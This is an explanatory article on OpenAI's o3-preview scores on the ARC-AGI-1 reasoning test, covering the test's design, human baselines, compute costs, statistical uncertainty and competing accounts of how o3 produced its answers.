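# OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI reasoning test: scores, cost and the dispute over what they showed

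## The ARC-AGI test and the scores before o3

ARC-AGI is a test of abstract reasoning made up of small puzzles on coloured grids. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published it in 2019, when people could solve most of the puzzles but AI systems could not. o3 is an OpenAI language model trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. On 20 December 2024 ARC Prize, which organises the test, announced in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that a preview version of o3 had scored 76 percent, or 88 percent with about 170 times as much computing. Earlier that year OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 5 percent. AI researchers have argued since then about whether o3's result showed reasoning or only the effect of a great deal of computing.

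The organisers are the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet set up in 2024 with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop. They now call the 2019 puzzles ARC-AGI-1, to distinguish them from ARC-AGI-2, a harder 2025 set in the same format. All scores below are on ARC-AGI-1.

### What a puzzle looks like

Each puzzle begins with a few pairs of grids, usually three. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid (the input) into the second (the output). The solver has to infer the rule from these examples and apply it to a new input grid to construct the missing output. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives an example in which the input contains a red object and a blue object with a gap between them. In the output, the red object has moved until it touches the blue one. Other puzzles require completing a symmetrical pattern, picking out the object that appears most often,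 or extending a diagonal line that bounces when it hits an obstacle.

A grid can be anything from a single cell to 30 rows by 30 columns, though the median is about nine by ten, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver chooses the output grid's size and fills in every cell, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. The rules allow two answers per test grid (Chollet's original paper allowed three), partly because a few examples can leave a rule slightly ambiguous. Some puzzles have more than one test grid, which is why a score on 100 puzzles need not be a whole number, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024).

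A language model normally gets an ARC-AGI puzzle as text, with a digit for each colour, instead of the coloured squares that people see, according to *OpenAI's o3* (2024), an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects. A full-sized grid becomes 900 digits.

Chollet wanted a test on which knowing more facts would give nobody an advantage, so he restricted the puzzles to what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, a small set of assumptions about the world that all people share from early childhood. People assume that objects hold together, persist when hidden and affect one another by contact, and that some things act towards goals. They also assume that small quantities can be counted and compared, and that shapes have an inside and an outside and can be mirrored, rotated or enlarged. No puzzle needs a number much above ten, and none contains language, arrows or pictures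 of cats or dogs.

### What "efficient" meant in 2019

The puzzles grew out of Chollet's objection that AI researchers measured progress by systems' skill at particular tasks, such as chess. He argued that, given unlimited training data or enough hand-built knowledge, a system can reach almost any level at one task without being able to do anything else. He proposed defining intelligence instead as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills", where priors are whatever is built into the system before it starts to learn.

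The paper turns this into a formula. Leaving out the weighting and averaging over tasks, the quantity for each task is

(skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience).

Skill is the system's level of performance on a task. Chollet defines the other three terms using the shortest computer program that solves the task at that level. Priors are the share of that program that the system's starting state already accounts for. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while learning, measured on the same scale. Generalization difficulty is the share of the program that remains unexplained given both the starting system and the shortest program that does best on the training examples. If two systems start with the same priors and reach the same skill, the one that needed fewer examples is more intelligent. A system that starts with the solution built in faces almost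 no generalization difficulty, so its intelligence score is close to zero however well it performs.

An ARC-AGI score is the percentage of puzzles solved, and calculating it involves none of this. The test's design reflects the definition instead. Each puzzle follows a different rule, gives the solver only a handful of examples, and is supposed to require only the prior knowledge of a small child. *PotARCin* (2026), a later paper on the same puzzles, describes the example pairs as the experience and the rule that the solver infers from them as the new skill.

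The denominator includes only information, not computing, time or money. Chollet discussed those separately, as kinds of efficiency that could be added to the definition, but he thought information was more useful to measure at that stage. Read literally, the 2019 definition does not penalise a system that spends a lot of money on electricity to solve a puzzle, provided that it learns the rule from the three examples and did not already have the answer.

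By 2024 the organisers were using "efficient" more broadly. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* defended limits on computing because they make researchers confront efficiency, "an important part of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with a human breadth of ability). Mitchell also counted low use of computing among the assumptions that made the test attractive to her, though she noted that Chollet had mentioned it only as something one might want. So "efficient" had two meanings when o3 arrived, and a system could do well by one and badly by the other.

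### Four sets of puzzles and a spending limit

ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 puzzles in four sets. The 400 training puzzles are fairly easy and teach the format. The 400 Public Evaluation puzzles are harder, and researchers use them to test their own systems. Anyone can download these puzzles with their solutions, and many language models have probably been trained on them. ARC Prize keeps the 100 Private Evaluation puzzles secret and uses them to score contest entries, which run on a machine with no internet connection.

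Commercial models such as GPT-4o cannot enter under those conditions, because they run on their owners' computers and testers must send the puzzles there. In mid-2024 ARC Prize introduced the Semi-Private Evaluation set for these models, with another 100 unpublished puzzles. It is called semi-private because a puzzle may leak once it has passed through a company's servers.

Chollet meant the evaluation sets to be equally hard, but they are not. ARC Prize reran the winning program from the 2020 contest, and it solved 39 percent of the Public Evaluation set but only 17 percent of the Semi-Private set. The program predates the Semi-Private set by four years and could not have absorbed solutions from the internet, so the gap probably arose because the public puzzles are easier or because the program was fitted too closely to them. Scores on different sets are therefore not directly comparable.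 The hidden sets are also small, and a system that solves half of such puzzles on average can easily score five points higher or lower on any particular hundred.

ARC Prize also limits money and computing, because otherwise the test would reward whoever owned the most hardware. It conceded that exhaustive search could solve ARC-AGI-1 without such limits, and that this would not be very expensive for someone with a data centre. Entries to the 2024 contest, held on the competition website Kaggle, got one graphics chip for up to 12 hours. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) values that at about $10 of computing. The separate public leaderboard, which admits commercial models, allowed $10,000.

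The original rule, which Interconnects quotes, applied the $10,000 limit to the Public and Semi-Private sets together, a total of 500 puzzles, or $20 a puzzle. ARC Prize's current policy applies the same limit to any single run on a semi-private set, which would allow $100 a puzzle for a set of 100.

### How well people do

Two people tried the Private Evaluation set when it was new. They scored 97 and 98 percent, and between them they solved every puzzle. The claim that the puzzles are easy for humans is based on these two people's scores.

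In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) ran a far larger study on the published puzzles. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, gave most of them five random puzzles each, and allowed three attempts per puzzle. About ten people tried each puzzle. Participants averaged 76.2 percent on the easier training puzzles and 64.2 percent on the Public Evaluation set. With two attempts, which is what AI systems get, they averaged 60.2 percent on the Public Evaluation set, and only this figure should be compared with a model's score on that set.

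Even the 60 percent figure is uncertain, because a quarter of the participants on the evaluation puzzles quit before finishing. Depending on how they would have done on the rest, the two-attempt average could be between 52 and 65 percent. Participants earned $10 plus a possible $1 bonus, so they had little reason to persist with a hard puzzle. Still, 790 of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one person. A small group misses almost none of these puzzles, even though the average person misses many.

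Nobody has published a comparable average for the Semi-Private set, on which ARC Prize tests commercial models. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the successor test, lists the lack of an official human baseline for the hidden puzzles as a defect of ARC-AGI-1. "Human level" on this test can therefore mean about 60 percent or about 98 percent, depending on which people the model is compared with.

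### Search programs and the 49 percent finding

The first contest, on Kaggle in 2020, drew 913 teams, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on a later version of the test. The winner solved 20 percent of the Private Evaluation set by brute-force program search. The winner wrote a library of simple grid operations by hand. The program tried a very large number of combinations of these operations, kept those that turned the example inputs into the example outputs, and applied them to the test grid. No entry that relied on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, scored above 1 percent.

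The organisers later pooled all the 2020 entries and found that the teams had together solved 49 percent of the private puzzles. Nearly all of the teams had used some form of brute-force search. Chollet and colleagues concluded that a large part of the test was too vulnerable to such methods to measure progress towards general intelligence.

They also go too far in describing the 49 percent as a score that one could have achieved in 2020 by combining the entries. A combined system would still have had to choose two answers per grid without knowing which of several hundred programs had got it right. The finding shows only how many puzzles search could solve, though that is still damaging to the test. The best single entry of this kind reached 40 percent, in 2024.

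### Language models before o3

From 2020 to 2023, language models grew much larger, but their scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely rose. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, solved none of the Public Evaluation set when researchers simply showed it the puzzles and asked for the answers. Knoop put the score of GPT-4 (2023) at 2 percent. On the Private Evaluation set, the best result from any method rose only from 20 percent in 2020 to 33 percent at the end of 2023.

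Progress sped up in 2024, at first because of what people built around the models. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle, ran them all on the example pairs, and kept those that reproduced the outputs. This scored 43 percent on the Semi-Private set, compared with 5 percent for GPT-4o alone. Jeremy Berman did something similar with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that his system generated up to 500 programs per puzzle and repeatedly used the most successful ones as starting points for new variants. It raised the model's score from 14 percent to 53.6 percent.

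The ARChitects, the team that won the 2024 contest, used a different method called test-time training. Their system briefly retrained a small language model on the examples in each puzzle before answering it, and solved 53.5 percent of the Private Evaluation set. A rival team, MindsAI, reached 55.5 percent with the same technique but did not release its code, so it could not claim a prize. No one won the $600,000 grand prize, which required a score of 85 percent.

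OpenAI released o1, the predecessor of o3, as a preview in September 2024 and in full that December. Before it answers, a model like o1 writes a long text, called its chain of thought, in which it breaks the problem into steps and tries them out. Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and companies charge by the token. The computing used to run a finished model, as opposed to training it, is called inference compute, and longer chains of thought use more of it. Asking the same question many times also uses more inference compute. Each complete attempt, with its own chain of thought, is called a sample, and a simple way to choose one answer is to take the most common one among the samples.

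The table gives the scores of models that answered directly, without an external search program. The first four rows come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The rest come from its *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), which covers the full o1 at three settings for reasoning time.

| Model | Semi-Private set | Public Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | 4.5% | 8% |
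| GPT-4o | 5% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% |
| o1-preview | 18% | 21.2% |
| o1, low | 20.5% | – |
| o1, medium | 31% | – |
| o1, high | 35% | – |

The preview of o1 did little better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and took about 14 times as long per puzzle. The full version got three quite different scores, depending on the setting. At the low setting it used about 7,000 tokens and cost 43 cents per puzzle, and at the high setting it used 22,000 tokens and cost $1.31. Knoop's list of scores from the day o3 was announced has o1 at 32 percent on the high setting instead of 35, and o1 pro, a more expensive version, at roughly 50 percent.

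A model whose computing budget can be adjusted in this way no longer has a single score. Shortly before the o3 announcement, Chollet and colleagues had argued that results from search methods in general depend on both the method and the computing budget, so anyone who reports a result should also report the budget.

Methods that used little computing power were catching up as well. In its o3 announcement, ARC Prize mentioned that a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle entries could now solve 81 percent of the Private Evaluation set. ARC Prize did not explain how it chose among the entries' answers, so the figure is not comparable with the 53.5 percent scored by a single winning entry. But it means ARC-AGI-1 was already becoming less useful as a test before anyone outside OpenAI knew what o3 could do.

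## The December 2024 test: two compute settings, four scores

OpenAI revealed o3 on 20 December 2024, in a short livestream that ended twelve days of product announcements. Chief executive Sam Altman and research head Mark Chen presented the model's scores in programming, mathematics and science. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, then announced that o3 had scored 75.7 percent on the Semi-Private set. He also reported a second score, 87.5 percent, which he called "a capabilities demonstration". According to Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, a machine transcript of the event, he said the higher score came from asking o3 "to think longer". OpenAI was not yet selling the model, so outside researchers could not repeat the test.

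### How ARC Prize ran the test

ARC Prize tested o3-preview on the 100 Semi-Private puzzles and the 400 Public Evaluation puzzles. OpenAI chose the two compute settings. The model made 6 attempts at each puzzle at the low-compute setting and 1,024 at the high-compute setting. Mitchell understood this to mean that the system ran the same prompt separately each time and then returned the most common answer. OpenAI had trained the model on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and nobody outside the company knew how much that had helped.

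The prompt was a short instruction to "find the common rule that maps an input grid to an output grid", followed by the puzzle. *o3, Oh My*, a blog post that collected the first reactions, quotes Kamradt, who was surprised at how simple the prompt was, and Brandon McKinzie of OpenAI, who said he had written down a format that looked clean and the team had simply used it. By contrast, Greenblatt's GPT-4o system had needed a lot of prompt engineering.

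The Public Evaluation set served as a check for memorisation, since a model that has memorised its published solutions should score much higher on it than on the unpublished puzzles. Chollet and colleagues treated a result as overfitted if the two scores differed by more than ten points. One of the leading 2024 entries, by Ekin Akyürek and others, had failed this check, scoring 62.8 percent on the public puzzles and 47.5 percent on the Semi-Private ones. o3-preview's gaps were 7.1 points at the low-compute setting and 4 points at the high one. These are small, especially since the public puzzles seem to be easier.

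### The four scores

The table gives ARC Prize's published results without the costs. In its labels, "high efficiency" means the low-compute setting, with 6 samples, and "low efficiency" means the high-compute setting, with 1,024.

| Puzzle set | Compute setting | ARC Prize's label | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-Private (100) | Low | High efficiency | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 |
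| Semi-Private (100) | High | Low efficiency | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 |
| Public Evaluation (400) | Low | High efficiency | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | – |
| Public Evaluation (400) | High | Low efficiency | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | – |

Only the 75.7 percent score counted as an official result, because that run stayed within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit and the high-compute run cost far too much to qualify. The score took first place, 22 points above Berman's 53.6 percent.

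The 87.5 percent score was above the 85 percent required for the grand prize, but neither score could win it. OpenAI ran o3-preview on its own computers, so the model could not be tested on the Private Evaluation set.

### More attempts, not longer ones

Kamradt's phrase about thinking longer suggests that o3-preview reasoned at greater length in the high-compute run. The token counts for the Semi-Private set point to something else. Dividing the total by the number of samples gives the average length of one attempt:

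- Low compute: 33.5 million ÷ (100 × 6) ≈ 55,800 tokens per sample
- High compute: 5.7 billion ÷ (100 × 1,024) ≈ 55,700 tokens per sample

Each attempt was about 56,000 tokens long, or some 42,000 English words, at both settings. At the high-compute setting, the model made 170 times as many attempts (ARC Prize gives the ratio as roughly 172) and produced about 57 million tokens for each puzzle, as much text as several hundred novels.

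o3 took 13.8 minutes per puzzle at the high-compute setting and 1.3 minutes at the low one. It made 170 times as many attempts at the high setting but took only about eleven times as long, so many of the attempts must have run at the same time. At the pace of the low-compute run, making all 1,024 attempts one after another would have taken almost four hours per puzzle.

The low-compute setting of o3-preview was low only compared with the high-compute setting. It made six attempts at each puzzle and used about 335,000 tokens in total, about 15 times as many as the full version of o1 at its high setting, which used about 22,000. Even a single o3-preview attempt used more tokens, on average, than o1 used for a whole puzzle.

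The same division gives inconsistent results for the Public Evaluation set: 111 million tokens over 2,400 samples is about 46,000 tokens each, but 9.5 billion over 409,600 samples is only about 23,000. ARC Prize does not explain the difference in its report, so calculations about compute are safer on the Semi-Private set.

### What the extra compute bought

The score on the Semi-Private set rose by 11.8 points when the number of samples went from 6 to 1,024. That increase is about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added 1.6 points on average. On the Public Evaluation set, the score rose by 8.7 points, or 1.2 points per doubling.

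*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, describes a gain of 12 points for 175 times the cost as severe diminishing returns. (The survey's ratio is slightly higher because it divides rounded prices.) That description seems fair if the aim is to solve as many puzzles as possible with a given amount of computing.

Error rates are more informative than points gained near the top of the scale, because a system that already solves three quarters of the puzzles can gain at most 25 more points. The extra attempts roughly halved o3-preview's error rate, from 24.3 to 12.5 percent on the Semi-Private puzzles and from 17.2 to 8.5 percent on the public ones. Each doubling of the computing removed about 9 percent of the remaining errors. That matters to someone who needs a reliable answer and can wait, though 170 times the computing is a lot for that improvement.

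### How much 100 puzzles can tell

A score on 100 puzzles depends partly on which puzzles happen to be among them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. The typical size of the miss, called the standard error, is

√(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

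where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For o3-preview on the Semi-Private set this gives 4.3 points at the low-compute setting and 3.3 points at the high one. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it runs from 67 to 84 percent for the first score and from 81 to 94 percent for the second. With 400 puzzles the standard errors shrink to 1.9 and 1.4 points. (The formula assumes that every question is simply right or wrong. ARC Prize's fractional scores make the true errors slightly smaller.)

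The jump from o1 to o3-preview is too large to be due to chance. The livestream chart showed o1 at 32 percent on its high setting, and o3-preview's 75.7 percent is higher by about seven times the combined standard error.

The gain from extra compute is less certain. Both Semi-Private runs used the same puzzles, and Miller recommends comparing such runs question by question, which largely cancels out the luck of an easy or hard set. Without this pairing, the standard error of the 11.8-point difference is 5.4 points, and the true gain could be anywhere from 1 to 22 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that paired comparisons, combined with averaging over repeated answers, can detect differences several times smaller.

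This helps more if the two runs tended to solve and fail the same puzzles. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the range narrows to 4 to 19 points, or about 0.6 to 2.6 points per doubling of compute. The larger public set gives a range of 4 to 13 points even without pairing. More compute almost certainly helped, but 1.6 points per doubling is a rough estimate.

Kamradt's comparison with people is much less well supported. He told the livestream audience that human performance was comparable to the 85 percent threshold, and that going above it was a major milestone. But o3-preview's score of 87.5 percent is only 2.5 points above the threshold, less than one standard error, so it does not establish that the model performed above that level.

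The line itself is also doubtful, because the estimate of about 85 percent for the average person came, according to Mitchell, from parts of the easier training set. Both of o3-preview's public scores are well above the average of about 60 percent that LeGris and colleagues measured for people on the same puzzles, but all four of its scores are below those of the two people who first tried the Private Evaluation set.

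The day after the announcement, Mitchell wrote that 100 puzzles were too few for strong conclusions and asked for a larger hidden set. 100 puzzles are too few to support conclusions about small differences, such as the one between 85 and 87.5, but the main result would have stood out even on a set half the size.

### Two points on a curve

Kamradt's chart plotted scores against compute per puzzle. Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, recorded scores of 8 percent for o1-mini, 13 for o1-preview, 25, 31 and 32 for o1 at its three settings, and 75.7 and 87.5 for o3. Many viewers took the chart as proof that o3 was much better than o1.

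The research organisation Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) disputes that reading. The chart's horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied the compute by the same factor, which makes enormous differences look modest. Forethought estimates that, compared with o1's low setting, o3 used more than 10 times as much inference compute on its low setting and more than 1,000 times as much on its high setting. Nobody had published scores for the two models at the same level of compute, so both could in principle lie on the same curve, with o3 further along it.

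o1's scores leave open how much of o3's lead came from using more tokens. In figures ARC Prize published in 2025, o1 rose from 20.5 percent with about 7,000 tokens per puzzle to 35 percent with about 22,000. If it had kept gaining at the same rate for every doubling of tokens, it would have reached about 70 percent at the 335,000 that o3-preview used in its low-compute run, not far below o3's 75.7 percent. The same calculation with the livestream chart's scores for o1, 25 and 32 percent, and the same token counts gives only 49 percent.

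In both sets of figures, o1 gained much less from medium to high compute than from low to medium. This suggests that it was already levelling off and would have scored lower than either number, so neither is a forecast. Forethought also thought it likely that o3 performed better for the same compute, since the two models' points seem to follow different lines. It concluded that the public data were only weak evidence for this, especially because OpenAI had trained o3-preview on some of the ARC puzzles.

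The two o3 scores also don't show how its performance changed between the two compute settings. The score might have climbed steadily up to 1,024 samples, or it might have reached 87 percent by the sixtieth sample and stayed there, in which case more than nine tenths of the computing added nothing to the score. ARC Prize claimed only that performance on new puzzles improved with more compute "at least up to this level", which is as much as two scores can support. A few runs in between, at 30 or 200 samples, would have shown much of the curve's shape, as would a score for a single sample, which the published table does not include.

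### Chollet's verdict

Chollet had argued for years that language models could not adapt to problems unlike those in their training data, and ARC-AGI was his evidence. On the day of the announcement, he wrote in ARC Prize's report that o3 could adapt to such problems. He called the result a genuine breakthrough and a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". Four years of ever larger GPT models had raised the score by only five points. He wrote that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced o3's results, so something about the new system had to be different in kind.

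The four-year comparison makes the improvement look more sudden than it was, because it leaves out the much higher scores of o1, which worked by the same general method, and of the search programs that Berman and Greenblatt had built around ordinary language models. But those programs depended on code that people had written specifically for these puzzles, and o3-preview got much further with a one-line instruction. Chollet is also a more credible source than OpenAI, because he was a critic of language models conceding that one had passed his own test.

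He was equally firm that o3 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI). He wrote that passing ARC-AGI was never meant to prove that, and that o3 still failed some puzzles people find very easy, which he took as a sign of "fundamental differences with human intelligence". He proposed instead that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He expected the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2 to show that they could still devise such tasks.

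Even at the high-compute setting, o3-preview missed 34 of the 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize released the model's attempts and asked the public to help work out what the failures had in common. Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, a repost of a New Scientist article, cites Knoop as saying that more than 100 puzzles went unsolved despite very large amounts of computing. That cannot be right for the high-compute runs, whose scores imply about 47 failures across both sets.

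### First reactions

Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, reported in Fortune that some people were already asking whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, and quoted Chollet's answer that it had not. The headline is slightly inaccurate in saying that the "next phase" begins with o3. On the livestream, Altman used "the next phase of AI" for reasoning models in general, beginning with o1, and no one from OpenAI claimed that o3 was AGI.

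Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, thought people were reading too much into the ARC-AGI score. In remarks that *o3, Oh My* reproduces, he said AI had a long history of benchmarks that supposedly required superintelligence, until a model beat them and turned out to be underwhelming. He was more excited by o3's score of 25 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems on which no earlier model had scored above 2 percent.

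His colleague Jason Wei wrote that OpenAI had gone from o1 to o3 in three months, whereas the older approach of training ever larger models had produced a new one every year or two. *o3, Oh My* put the real interval at four or five months, because OpenAI had delayed announcing o1 until after safety testing but announced o3 before it. Forethought's more serious objection was that the rise from 32 to 88 percent came with about a thousandfold increase in computing, so not all of it should be counted as three months of progress.

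Mitchell called o3's performance "quite amazing" but was not sure what it showed. A system can solve a puzzle in which an object keeps its shape without having a concept of shape that it could use elsewhere. Her example was a DeepMind program that had learned to play the video game Breakout extremely well. When researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the program's performance collapsed, so it had apparently never learned what a paddle was. She wanted to see o3 tested on variations of the puzzles it had solved, and on the same concepts outside coloured grids. ARC Prize had run neither kind of test in December.

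Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told New Scientist that he too found the leap very impressive, but that nobody could judge how impressive it was without knowing more about how o1 and o3 worked. If o3 had been able to practise on ARC problems beforehand, for instance, the achievement would be smaller. He did not expect the question to be settled until someone built an open-source equivalent that other researchers could examine.

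## How o3 may have produced its answers

Dietterich's complaint still stands, because OpenAI never published o3-preview's method. The company also hides its models' raw chains of thought from users. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, gives competitive advantage as one reason.

Outsiders have had to guess how o3 produced its answers from scores, token counts and staff remarks. Chollet guessed that o3 was a search system with a language model inside it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes Interconnects, thought it was just a language model with a lot of extra training, run many times. Later evidence favours Lambert's view, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company got from 1,024 answers to the ones it submitted.

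### Chollet's account: searching through written programs

Chollet pictures an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing. He calls them "vector programs" because they are patterns of numbers inside the network, not lines of code. A prompt retrieves the matching program, which the model then runs on the input. The model can become very good at any task it has a program for. But an ARC puzzle follows a rule the model has not seen before, so solving it requires building a new program from old pieces. Chollet thought the GPT models could not do this, which would explain their very low scores.

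In his December report for ARC Prize, he proposed that o3 builds the new program by search. Spelled out, the conjecture goes like this:

1. The model studies the example grids and starts to write a chain of thought describing how to turn each input into its output. Chollet treats this text as a program in ordinary language.
2. It writes several alternative continuations, so the chain branches into a tree.
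3. A second model, the evaluator, judges which branches look promising. The system extends those and backs out of the others.
4. The language model follows the finished instructions on the test grid and writes the answer.

He compared this to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves and mostly explores the branches that have looked best so far.

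Chollet said he was speculating. He thought a tree search over an enormous number of paths would explain why one puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens. But 1,024 separate attempts of about 56,000 tokens each would add up to the same total without any tree search. The token counts are also consistent with a small tree search inside each attempt. Chollet also recalled that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had hinted in 2023 at research along these lines, but that is evidence about a different company.

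Chollet had long recommended program search guided by deep learning as the best path to AGI, so his account of o3 partly vindicated him. He saw two important differences from what he had meant. One was in how candidate solutions are checked. The search programs of 2020 and Greenblatt's system could run their candidates on the example pairs, but a computer cannot run English instructions this way, so another model has to judge them. That model may judge badly when a puzzle is unlike anything in its training. This is a real weakness, although a model can also work through the examples in its chain of thought and compare its results with the given outputs, which provides a fallible check against the puzzle itself.

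Chollet also believed that o3, unlike AlphaZero, could not learn on its own. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and the rules of the game determined who had won. Chollet thought o3 depended instead on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled.

Other people also doubted that o3 was just a model. Willison wasn't sure that it still qualified as a language model, and Mitchell, in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, called "model" a misnomer for a system that includes one. She described both Chollet's and Lambert's guesses and wrote that she did not know who was right.

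### Lambert's account: one model and a lot of training

Lambert at first believed something close to Chollet's theory about o1. Shortly before the o3 announcement, he changed his mind in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), arguing that reinforcement learning alone could produce a model like o1. In this training, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks with tests, and the chains of thought that led to right answers become more likely. Checking its work helps the model get more answers right, so training reinforces this behavior without anyone having to program the model to backtrack. Lambert had seen this on a small scale in his own group's model, Tulu 3, which started writing phrases like "wait, let me check that" when the researchers trained it for longer than was useful.

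OpenAI had published a chart on which o1's accuracy rose steadily with the computing it used per question. This seemed to require search, because OpenAI appeared to be controlling how much computing o1 used. Lambert pointed out that OpenAI could have made the chart without that control, by asking each question many times, sorting the responses by length and plotting the accuracy of each group.

On this view the model still searches, but in a looser sense. *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, calls this implicit search. The model tries an idea, finds a problem and tries another, all in one continuous text. Chollet's description of a chain of thought as a program fits this quite well. The two accounts disagree about whether anything outside the model builds a search tree and scores its branches.

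Lambert extended the argument to o3 on the day of the announcement. He wrote in Interconnects that there was no evidence beyond hearsay for tree search, and that the simplest explanation was o1's method on a larger scale. He later told a reader that many OpenAI employees had given him "a nod of approval" when he dropped the search theory. This account is also hearsay, but it matches OpenAI's public statements.

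OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese said at the time that the o-series models were "just" language models trained with reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*. He attributed o3's improvement over o1 to more of that training.

OpenAI gave more detail in February 2025 in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which compares two approaches to problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. For a specialised version of o1, engineers designed a procedure that generated 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem, grouped the programs that behaved alike, ranked them with a learned scoring function and submitted up to 50. That system scored 213 points. An early version of o3 scored 396 without the procedure, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It had learned some of the same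 techniques by itself. On hard problems, it often wrote a slow but simple program as well as a fast one, then compared their outputs to catch mistakes.

This is the best evidence for Lambert's account, because it comes from the people who built o3 and describes what the model did. But it may not apply to ARC, because the model could run code in these contests and OpenAI has not said whether it could do so on the puzzles. McAleese's remark is also about the model itself, not anything OpenAI may have built around it for the test.

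### What DeepSeek's models added

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published two reasoning models that outsiders could run and study. R1 learned partly from human-labelled examples of reasoning, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone. Knoop analysed both for ARC Prize. On the Semi-Private set R1 scored 15.8 percent and R1-Zero 14 percent, a gap well within the margin of error for 100 puzzles. Neither used search, yet both came fairly close to the 20.5 percent that o1 scored at its low setting.

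Knoop concluded that a model can learn accurate, readable reasoning without human labels wherever a computer can check the answers, though he thought reasoning across a wider range of subjects still required labels. So Chollet was wrong, at least in fields like mathematics, to treat dependence on human-labelled reasoning as an inherent limit of such systems. In a statement about o1 that Lambert quotes, OpenAI had already reported finding that a model trained on its own chains of thought could do better than one trained on chains written by people. However, R1-Zero scored only 14 percent to o3-preview's 76, and its result cannot show how OpenAI trained o3. Knoop only predicted that a scaled-up R1-Zero would beat ARC-AGI-1 without labels.

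Knoop's analysis also separates two methods that Chollet's report had treated as one. Knoop uses "search" to mean exploring several continuations at each step of a chain of reasoning, and "sampling" to mean writing many complete chains in parallel. His table lists o3-preview as using both. This is also a conjecture, since Knoop wrote that ARC Prize had to speculate because of OpenAI's secrecy. The table lists o1 as using no search, although ARC Prize had guessed in September 2024 that o1 did search or backtrack over its reasoning.

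Chollet does not appear to have explicitly withdrawn the tree-search conjecture. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) still describe a chain of thought as a program in natural language, but they now stress refinement, in which a system repeatedly improves one candidate in response to feedback. Their examples are passages in which Claude Opus 4.5 and the open model QwQ 32B express doubt about their answers and recheck them, which is the behaviour Lambert described. One variety they list uses a separate verifier model to guide refinement, so their theory still includes an evaluator. The paper discusses reasoning models in general and provides no new evidence about o3-preview.

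### From 1,024 answers to two

The rules allowed only two answers per test grid, so OpenAI needed a way to choose among the samples. The simplest is to submit the most common grids. This is called a majority vote, or consensus, though a grid can win without a majority.

Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of producing the right grid for a puzzle and a 20 percent chance of producing one particular wrong grid. The rest of the time, it makes a different mistake on each attempt. In 1,024 attempts, it would produce the right grid about 307 times, that wrong grid about 205 times, and about 512 other wrong grids that each appear only once. The right grid would get the most votes, despite having less than a third of them, because there are many ways to get a grid wrong and most wrong answers differ from one another.

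With only six attempts, the same model would fail to produce the right grid about 12 percent of the time. More samples therefore help by reducing the effect of bad luck. If the two percentages were swapped, the right grid would come second and still count, because a second submission is allowed. But if the model produced two wrong grids more often than the right one, extra samples would make failure more likely.

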